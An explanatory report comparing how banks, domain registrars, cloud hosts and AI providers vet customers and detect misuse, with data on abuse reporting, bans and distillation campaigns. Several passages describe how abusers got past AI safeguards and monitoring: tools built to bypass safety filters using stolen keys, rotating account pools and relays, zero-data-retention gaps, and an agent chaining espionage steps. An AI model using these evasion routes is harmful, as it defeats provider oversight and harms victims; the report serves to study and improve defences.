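Banks can reduce this cost by refusing whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking. Suppose a charity that works in a war zone earns its bank $300 a year, while the stricter checks cost $1,000. The bank saves money by closing the account even if it believes the charity is honest. A count of mistaken suspicions wouldn't include this closure, because the bank never judged the charity to be criminal.

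The experiments offer some evidence that institutions would rather refuse risky customers than examine them. In the draft of the bank study, companies linked to Pakistan or demanding secrecy got fewer replies and more refusals, but banks didn't ask them for more proof of identity. Between the two rounds of *Global Shell Games*, refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent of emails, while demands for some form of ID fell from about 20 to 15 percent. The change in the pool of firms may explain part of both shifts.

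Entire countries can lose access in this way. Nazzari and Reuter describe how South Sudan has struggled to meet FATF's standards. As a result, it has difficulty getting international finance and has received less development aid. US regulators encourage banks to manage each customer's risk instead of turning away entire categories, according to FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, but a small, risky account can still be unprofitable.

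A government can also narrow access by changing what the checks require. FinCEN's November 2026 proposal would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owner. Many immigrants who pay US taxes have only an ITIN, so some honest business owners may find it harder to open an account. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors justify it. Once an institution holds identity records, a government may want them for a new purpose. WilmerHale warns that Congress or a future administration may investigate whether banks supplied immigration status information to help immigration enforcement.

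### The value of a record

Even if the system stops little money, its defenders can argue that it helps convict criminals. Over fiscal years 2023 to 2025, bank reports covered the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases that IRS criminal investigators recommended for prosecution. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI counted 2,795 convicted people with ties to such reports.

These figures don't show that the reports were necessary. Investigators may search the database as a matter of routine, and the IRS (2026) says its investigators search it in 94 percent of cases. A person can also appear in it because of an innocent cash deposit. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a bank report, which was 11.7 percent of those the IRS unit opened in fiscal year 2025. A fuller answer isn't available because, as GAO has found, the government doesn't consistently track the results of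 its work against illicit finance.

Anthony (2026) uses similar figures to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the reports, doesn't work. But three-quarters of those 28.7 million reports are cash reports that banks must file automatically. The comparison also leaves out reports that strengthen a case already under way by adding details or confirming other evidence, and Nazzari and Reuter found good evidence that reports do this.

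Identity checks help investigators even when they let the wrong person in. A list of transfers is much less useful to a prosecutor if nobody knows who owned the account. Similarly, an AI provider that approves a dishonest user may at least be able to tell the police who he is. It can show what he did only if it kept his requests, which it may not have done under zero data retention.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rules meant to reduce the effort banks spend on formalities. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes them as a shift from technical compliance toward effectiveness. FinCEN accepts that a bank's program can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction, as Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) notes. That standard is sensible, but regulators will struggle to apply it until somebody tracks which checks and reports help.

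### Legal duties and recoverable losses

Banks' experience favors customer checks more than it would if banks operated under the same conditions as AI companies. One reason is that the law requires banks to check customers and report suspicions, and a bank that fails to do so can face a large fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025 across three cases, including one against TD Bank. AI companies' identity checks are largely voluntary, although officials have proposed similar duties for cloud computing companies.

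The law also connects banks to one another. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN forwarded 1,065 law enforcement requests about 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions, asking whether they held matching accounts or transactions. It received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per suspect. More than 7,200 institutions have also registered to share information directly with each other. Without a comparable system, an AI company sees only a user's activity on its own service.

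Second, a bank can sometimes get stolen money back. Of the $362.6 million reported to FinCEN's recovery program in fiscal year 2025, its partners froze half and returned $95.5 million to victims that year. The share recovered is probably lower for thefts in general, since these were noticed and reported early enough to attempt a recovery. An AI provider can't take back working attack code, even if it closes the account of the person who obtained it.

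## How do cloud and domain companies deal with abusive customers?

Cloud and domain companies deal with abuse when they notice it or when somebody complains. Unlike banks, which must check their customers by law, they have mostly been free to accept anyone who can pay. Most AI providers work in a similar way, and their customers can also sign up online in minutes.

A phishing site, which imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords, typically depends on two companies. A registrar sells the site's domain name, such as example.com, and a hosting or cloud company rents out the computers that deliver its pages. Either can take the site offline.

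### From sign-up to suspension

A new customer typically enters a name, an email address and a payment card and accepts a contract. For example, Microsoft requires Azure customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details and to take responsibility for what their own users do, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit over stolen accounts.

Companies often verify little of the contact details customers give them. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of malicious domain registrations, tested what 31 registrars check before a sale. Twenty-six sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that the phone number worked, and seven noticed a postal code with missing digits.

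*Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of hosting providers, found that once an account is open, they monitor it mainly to keep their services running, not to find abuse. Only a few look at what customers' websites contain, for example by scanning files for known malware.

Hosts and registrars therefore rely heavily on outsiders to send complaints to their abuse desks, often at an email address that begins with "abuse@". A useful complaint gives the exact web address, the time and some evidence. The desk checks the complaint, then asks the customer to fix the problem, removes the offending file or suspends the account. A registrar can act only on the whole domain, by deleting it or making it lead nowhere. If hackers have planted a phishing page on a bakery's website, acting on the domain would take the bakery's whole site offline, so the host or the owner should remove the page instead.

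The survey *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* describes most of the work of dealing with abusive customers as voluntary. Registrars have contracts with ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, but Nosyk and colleagues write that for years the contracts set no clear deadlines for answering complaints.

It can also be hard to tell which company should get the complaint. Cloudflare, for example, relays traffic between visitors and millions of websites, which hides where a site is hosted. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found two internet addresses that each served more than 230,000 attack domains, which it attributes to the use of Cloudflare's service. Blocking those addresses would presumably cut off many legitimate sites as well, and the study suggests that attackers choose reputable companies for that reason. Attack domains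 are probably also concentrated at these companies partly because the companies are so large.

### Why new accounts start small

Many cloud companies limit what a new customer can do, such as how many computers they can rent or how many emails they can send, and raise the limit as the customer pays bills and causes no trouble. This lets the company judge customers by how they behave while they can't yet do much damage. This form of vetting takes little work because nobody has to read an application or guess at anyone's intentions.

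Suppose a company takes two days to notice a spammer. If a new account can send a million messages a day, he sends two million before losing it. If it can send only 200 a day, he sends 400, and he would need 5,000 accounts to reach two million. At even $1 per account for a working card and phone number, those would cost him $5,000. Most honest newcomers would never reach the limit. The limit also protects the company from losses, since cloud customers often pay after use and a fraudster with a stolen card can run up a large bill that nobody will pay.

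Some registrars apply the same idea. In 2023, GoDaddy let any customer use its domain API, but by June 2024 it had reserved some features for customers who owned a minimum number of domains or paid for a discount club membership. At another registrar, Nosyk and colleagues found that a new account couldn't add a domain containing a famous brand's name to its cart, while an older account could.

Limiting each account does little if attackers can easily open more accounts. Of the 14,474 malicious domains in the INFERMAL study, 4,423 were on sale at a discount limited to one domain. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that attackers got around this limit by creating accounts automatically, which four of the registrars allowed. Attackers can also wait for an account's limit to rise, or steal an account that already has a high limit.

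For an AI provider, usage limits on new accounts should work well against spam and scams, where harm grows with the number of requests, but they do little to stop a user who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Do complaints get anything taken down?

Researchers have reported some malicious sites, left others unreported, and compared how many in each group disappeared to test whether reporting helps get sites removed. They needed the unreported group because many malicious sites disappear anyway.

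Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, studied the effect of sending abuse notices about sites that the public had reported to StopBadware, an anti-malware nonprofit, over two months in 2011. Detailed notices to site owners, hosts and registrars sped up clean-up considerably. Notices that barely described the problem worked about as well as sending nothing, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

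Abuse desks can receive thousands of complaints a day, and industry guides advise them to consider who is complaining. Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether the sender's identity affects cleanup. They studied 486 websites hacked by a criminal network called Asprox and told nobody about a randomly chosen group of roughly half. For the rest, they sent the host and the site's owner the same report from one of three randomly assigned senders: an unknown person using Gmail, Delft University of Technology or StopBadware.

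Reports from all three senders worked much better than no report. In the first wave of attacks, the sites that were cleaned took a median of two to four days with a report and 14 days without one. StopBadware had the highest success rate in that wave, 81 percent against 65 percent for the university, but with only about 20 sites per sender, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second wave, which had about 60 sites per sender, the three did about equally well. Fewer sites got cleaned in that wave, probably because the attackers had made the infection harder for a host to confirm.

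*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a much larger test, run in December 2022. The test concerned PDF files that attackers plant on other people's websites to lure visitors from search results. The researchers split about 17,700 affected sites into two groups and sent reports about one group every ten days for a month.

| What the researchers reported | Time since first report | Cleaned up, reported | Cleaned up, not reported |
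|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sites, 2011 | 1 day | 32% | 13% |
| Malware sites, 2011 | 16 days | 62% | 45% |
| Hacked sites, first wave, 2014 | 16 days | 65–81% | 35% |
| Hacked sites, second wave, 2015 | 16 days | 44–49% | 26% |
| Malicious PDFs, 2022 | 30 days | 30% | 6% |

The reports helped in every test, but each time a substantial share of the reported material stayed online. Some recipients in the PDF study read the complaint narrowly. About 7 percent removed only the few files named in the email and ignored the full list attached to it. Another 10 percent removed at least some of the listed files but left similar ones that the researchers hadn't reported.

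AI has since made it much easier to find sites to report. *ReDence* (2026) describes an automated system that visits a website, clicks through it and writes up the evidence it finds. In October 2026 it examined 552,809 newly active sites and flagged 4,054 as scams. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed all but 12, a very low error rate given that fewer than 1 percent of sites are malicious. They also checked 2,000 of the sites it had passed and found one scam. This suggests that it missed a few hundred in total, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain.

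The researchers reported all 4,042 confirmed scams at once. The share that was offline rose from 17.7 percent to 41.3 percent in a week, but some of that rise would have happened anyway, and there was no unreported group for comparison. Of the 71 companies involved, 27 never replied and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 said the reports had contributed to the removal of 583 sites. After a week, 80 percent of the sites posing as banks or card companies were offline, compared with only 22 percent of the fake home-improvement businesses. An abuse desk can easily see that a copy of a bank's login page is fraudulent, but it can't easily tell whether a roofer intends to do the work.

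One test found no benefit from reporting. Nosyk and colleagues complained to registrars about 768 phishing domains, which stayed up for 70 minutes on average, against 61 minutes for domains they didn't report. The likely explanation is that a complaint helps if it tells the company something new. All the domains in this test were already on public blocklists, which registrars may follow, while Çetin and colleagues used a private list.

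The one-hour figure covers only domains that were suspended within a month, so it leaves out those that registrars suspended later or never. The study also measured from when a domain appeared on a blocklist, which can be long after the abuse began. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that detection took a median of 16.3 days for phishing domains that attackers had registered themselves and 86 days for legitimate domains they had taken over. Most of the delay may therefore come before anyone complains, and a faster abuse desk can't shorten that part.

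### What attackers look for in a registrar

Registrars differ in their prices and checks, so researchers can look at which ones attackers choose. Nosyk and colleagues collected phishing domains that attackers had registered between August 2023 and January 2024 and counted them for each combination of registrar and domain ending, such as .com or .top. They then estimated how the count varied with 14 features of the combination.

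In their model, combinations with a check of the customer's email or phone before purchase had about 70 percent fewer malicious domains than otherwise similar ones without it. The check's estimated coefficient is −1.21, so it multiplies the expected number of malicious domains by e^−1.21, or about 0.30.

| Feature | Malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
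| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| An API for registering domains or creating accounts | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |

The large figure for APIs fits other researchers' findings on bulk registration, which lets attackers replace blocked domains quickly. M3AAWG (2024), an industry group that fights online abuse, reports that the consulting firm Interisle found attackers exploiting cheap, unrestricted registration, especially where they could register in bulk. Nosyk and colleagues also included a measure of bulk search, a tool for checking many domain names at once, but don't list it among the significant factors.

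These findings are correlations. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the 401 percent figure doesn't mean an API causes that much abuse by itself. A registrar that offers an API may attract attackers for some other reason, or may sell more domains overall. The 14 features don't include the registrar's size.

A second model in the study partly addresses this problem by comparing the malicious domains with about 15,400 honest ones. It found that restrictions reduced the odds that a domain was malicious by only 19 percent. The two models aren't designed to be combined, but if restrictions cut malicious registrations by 63 percent and the odds by 19 percent, they would also be associated with about 54 percent fewer honest registrations. ICANN says the checks didn't appear to deter legitimate customers, but these numbers leave that quite uncertain, and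 Nosyk and colleagues say a more rigorous process may deter some honest customers.

Attackers who avoid one registrar may go to another. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study of China's .cn domain ending. Its registry began to demand more of applicants and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Spammers switched to other endings, so it is unclear how much spam the changes prevented overall. The benefit to .cn may not have lasted, since ICANN lists it among the most abused endings today even though it verifies identity. Denmark's .dk also verifies identity and has little abuse. ICANN attributes the difference to how well each check is carried out and to wider circumstances.

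How quickly a registrar suspended malicious domains had almost no relation to how many it attracted. Phishers can collect passwords within hours, and half of their domains cost about $2 or less, so they can treat losing a domain as an ordinary expense. Fast suspension still protects people who would have visited the site the next day, but it doesn't seem to drive attackers elsewhere, whereas inexpensive checks at the point of sale might.

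### When the account belongs to somebody else

Checks at sign-up don't screen people who later use someone else's account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139. Its members allegedly collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, built tools to get around the safety filters and resold the access. Microsoft says users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

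Azure OpenAI already required customers to meet eligibility criteria. According to the complaint, the stolen credentials belonged to legitimate customers, so vetting those customers more strictly would have made no difference. Protecting the keys better might have helped, and so might comparing an account's requests with its usual business. Replacing keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires in its cyber program, at least limits how long a stolen key works.

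The account records identified the victims of the theft, so Microsoft had to use the courts to find the culprits. A federal judge in Virginia allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and the filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On February 27, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two others it had identified in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, and said it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries. The court had not yet decided Microsoft's claims against anyone.

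Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and was a powerful deterrent. Some members turned on each other, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. These reactions are good evidence that the lawsuit worried them, but they don't show that the misuse stopped. According to the complaint, some of the defendants' tools also worked with other companies' AI services, so users who lost access to Azure may have had alternatives.

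Vetting is more likely to work when criminals open the accounts themselves. In another lawsuit, described by the legal blog internetcases, Microsoft alleges that two defendants created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to use its code-signing service, which certifies that software is authentic. They then allegedly sold the certificates to people who used them to disguise malware. A stricter identity check could have caught some of those accounts, or at least made it harder to create so many.

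### Proposals to make cloud companies check customers

Some researchers and officials want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) begin with a gap in US export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting them.

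Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the checks would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to train one of the most capable AI models. Providers would verify these customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer who fits a high-risk profile defined by the government. The government could then tell providers to refuse service to that customer. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

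A cloud company can apply such a threshold without reading its customers' data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A customer would reach the threshold after about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for nine and a half months. Very few customers rent that much, so checking each one thoroughly would add little to the total cost.

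A customer could evade the threshold by dividing the work among several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. The threshold would also need regular revision as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. The scheme covers only training, and someone who uses a finished model to write phishing emails would use far less computing than the threshold.

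In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they use, and to make sure that foreign resellers do the same. Companies would record details such as each customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Under the rule, the department could restrict or forbid service to particular people or countries.

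Industry groups objected that a company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everybody, including Americans. They also argued that foreign customers would move to non-US competitors to avoid the paperwork, that companies would have to hold more sensitive personal data, and that serious attackers would get past the checks with stolen identities or US front companies. The results from banks and shell-company providers partly support the last objection. The concern about competition is also plausible. Egan and Heim similarly argue against a total ban on Chinese access to US cloud services, which they think would reduce US companies' market share. They favor a high threshold partly to avoid burdening ordinary customers.

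Under the proposed rule, a provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an adequate program to detect and deter abuse. That would let the companies that are best at monitoring do less vetting, which is sensible if the government can judge whether a program works. The clean-up experiments suggest that the government might do so by reporting a random sample of known abuse and measuring how quickly each company responds.

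The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place.

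## How well do AI companies detect and stop misuse after access is given?

An AI provider can search its own traffic for misuse, whereas a web host often learns about a phishing site only when somebody complains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this and publish reports on some of the operations they stop. These reports are the main public evidence on how monitoring performs, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, presents them as its most notable finds, not as typical misuse.

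### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers. Anthropic runs them on users' requests and Claude's answers. Those that run before the user receives an answer can block it, while those that run afterward can only alert the company.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such research can help vaccine developers, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated. They traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays that carried its traffic,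 and alerted governments and other AI companies.

To trace one request to a whole platform, investigators have to work out which accounts belong together. They compare payment methods, network addresses, the timing of requests, and metadata (the technical details that accompany each request). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times.

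Honest accounts can match any one of these signals, since colleagues may share a company card and students in a dormitory may share a network address. Suppose each of two signals matches 1 percent of honest accounts by chance. If the signals are independent, only 0.01 percent of honest accounts match both. A provider with ten million honest accounts would still wrongly connect 1,000 of them to a criminal network.

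Such mistakes matter more when a company bans entire networks of accounts at once. OpenAI does this, removing thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by the company.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request wouldn't raise concern, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is harvesting the answers. To find patterns like this, Anthropic has used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations, and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual conversations and then summarizes the summaries.

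Human investigators try to establish who is behind the accounts, and users often reveal this in their conversations with the model. Operators at three Iranian propaganda institutions concealed their location when they signed up for Claude, then repeatedly mentioned their employers and job titles. Investigators also use evidence from outside the company's own systems. OpenAI connected two groups of ChatGPT accounts partly because fake X accounts associated with one group had reposted text that the other group generated.

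If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity instead of banning the account immediately, then ban it if the user doesn't provide proof. This is vetting, but it applies only to users who have already aroused suspicion, so it costs much less than checking every applicant.

Finally, companies share what they learn, such as the web addresses and account names an operation used. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its September report through outside tips. One came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. That tip led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Such sharing is voluntary, and AI companies have no equivalent of the US Treasury's requests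 to banks.

### Rivals that copy the model

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids rivals from doing it with Claude. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed.

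MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how long it watched before closing the accounts.

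Many of the accounts belonged to commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

The September report makes it possible to check whether the exposure and the bans had a lasting effect.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the later count |
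|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| Alibaba | not included | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu | not included | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not included | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

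DeepSeek and Moonshot returned within months and collected far more than before. The later counts total about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but bans didn't end the practice. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool.

Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' capabilities, and said it had disabled the accounts involved.

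Safeguards can still make copying slower and less rewarding, but they can also shift it to other models. Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's model, which they thought had weaker protection.

A provider can also make undetected copying less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI now show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. To test the value of this, OpenAI trained one version of a small model on full reasoning and another on summaries and final answers. According to 新智元, the version trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

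OpenAI also reported a large case, announcing on September 30, 2026, that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI connected part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI may well be right about who was responsible, but they are accusing competitors while campaigning for tighter export controls, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind the accusations.

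### A spying campaign built from ordinary steps

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage, breaking into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. People chose the goals and controlled the final download of stolen data. The agent did much of the work in between, including searching for weaknesses, using stolen credentials and moving through the victims' networks.

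*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared this group with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, sorted each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

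The spying group received the maximum risk score but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the whole set, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). A monitor that counts suspicious techniques would have ranked the group with dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because its agent chained the steps together and decided for itself what to try next. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions.

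The share of accounts that scored at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their sample contains only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so the real distribution of risk could be quite different if the most careful attackers escaped notice.

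### Seeing only part of an operation

An AI provider may see little of an operation it helps to expose. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the Russian operators ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for.

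OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on a six-category scale for the reach of influence operations, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior rather than propaganda. Those reports gave OpenAI a detailed account of the campaign, but banning the accounts probably did less to stop it, since the local researchers could carry on without ChatGPT.

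OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators also divide their work among several companies' models. One provider may see a request for dating profiles while another sees a request for portrait photographs, and neither has much reason to suspect fraud.

Google has an advantage here because it also investigates attacks from the victims' side, where it can notice AI misuse whichever company's model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from its Gemini models with the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery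 may have prevented that.

### How long misuse lasts before a company acts

Companies rarely publish both the date misuse began and the date they stopped it. The table gives the best estimates that their reports allow.

| Case | How long the misuse ran | What the company leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves using a stolen Claude API key | About three weeks | Exact dates |
| A hacktivist attacking European political groups with stolen keys | A month | Exact dates |
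| Bird flu researcher in an unsupported country | Several weeks | Start and ban dates |
| Dating apps with hidden AI personas | At least two weeks | Start and ban dates |
| Russian developers of drone swarm software | Up to 15 weeks | Ban date |
| Campaign to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning | Up to 13 weeks | Ban date |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 11 weeks | Ban date |
| MiniMax's distillation campaign | Unknown, but still active when caught | Start and ban dates |
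| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Unknown | Start and ban dates |

Some of these figures are inferences. The fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another on September 11, 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations the company stopped from December onward, so at least 11 weeks passed between that visible sign of coordination and the ban. For OpenAI's case, the upper limit is the time from the earliest known activity, in the first week of July, to the announcement on September 30, but the company may have acted well before then. Guru and colleagues don't say how long the espionage campaign lasted.

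Whether a few weeks is too slow depends on the harm. Faster detection would have helped a lot with the dating apps, where more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Stopping them a day earlier would have prevented about 170,000 messages.

Hackers can do harm before a company detects them. The data thieves took about three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems, so finding them after three weeks is too late to prevent the first break-in. Anthropic's most capable models now block some hacking requests in real time.

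The ban on the Mali account also came too late to stop the surveillance. A consultant had used Claude to build a platform for monitoring the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local computers with a different model, so closing his account ended only Claude's help with the engineering. A group in Yemen had likewise built its own simulation tools and test-fired a guided rocket before Anthropic banned it, although the test appears to have failed.

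Banned users may return, even after a quick ban. The operator of the platform for virologists regained access within days of the May 2026 bans and was using new identities within weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that also returned after a ban. OpenAI has tried to keep a scam operation in Cambodia from returning by blocking its new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

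### What eleven million bans can and can't measure

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the number rose sharply in 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
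| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. It may have become better at finding abuse, but there may also have been more of it. The total also covers very different offenses, including signing up from an unsupported location and repeatedly breaking Anthropic's usage rules.

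Accounts are also a poor unit for counting abusers. A reseller who loses 20,000 accounts adds 20,000 to the total, while a spy who loses one adds one. If Anthropic made new accounts harder to open, the number of bans might fall even as its protection improved. OpenAI has counted networks instead, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports more than 40 between 2024 and October 2025. Neither company's figures show which is better at catching misuse.

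The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in 2026. About 3.5 percent of banned users appealed, almost the same share as in the previous period, so the extra reversals aren't simply due to users being more willing to appeal. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously.

The main problem with these figures is that they leave out the misuse Anthropic missed, so the share it caught is unknown. If abusers opened 12 million accounts in the first half of 2026, banning 11.4 million of them would mean catching 95 percent. If they opened 100 million, it would mean catching 11 percent.

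Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. A classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018. New material may be much rarer than known material, or the classifier may miss much more of it.

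As with approved apps, a random sample of unflagged conversations could reveal what a provider misses, but it would have to be very large because serious misuse is rare. If one account in 100,000 were used to plan a cyberattack, a sample of 10,000 accounts would have about a 10 percent chance of including such an account.

A cheaper way to estimate a provider's detection rate is to use tips from outsiders. If journalists and other companies independently found 20 operations that used the provider's model, and the provider had already caught 12 of them, its detection rate would be about 60 percent. If it had caught 90 operations in all, it would have missed about 60 others. The true rate is probably lower, because outsiders and the provider are both more likely to notice conspicuous operations.

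In a search a little like an audit, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search shows how much a provider can find when it knows which institutions to check, but it can't provide a detection rate, because Anthropic chose the institutions for their connection to hostile states.

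### Blind spots

Zero data retention creates the most obvious gap, since investigators have no stored conversations to examine. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for virologists, the platform's users kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic now argues that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users and keep enough data to notice misuse.

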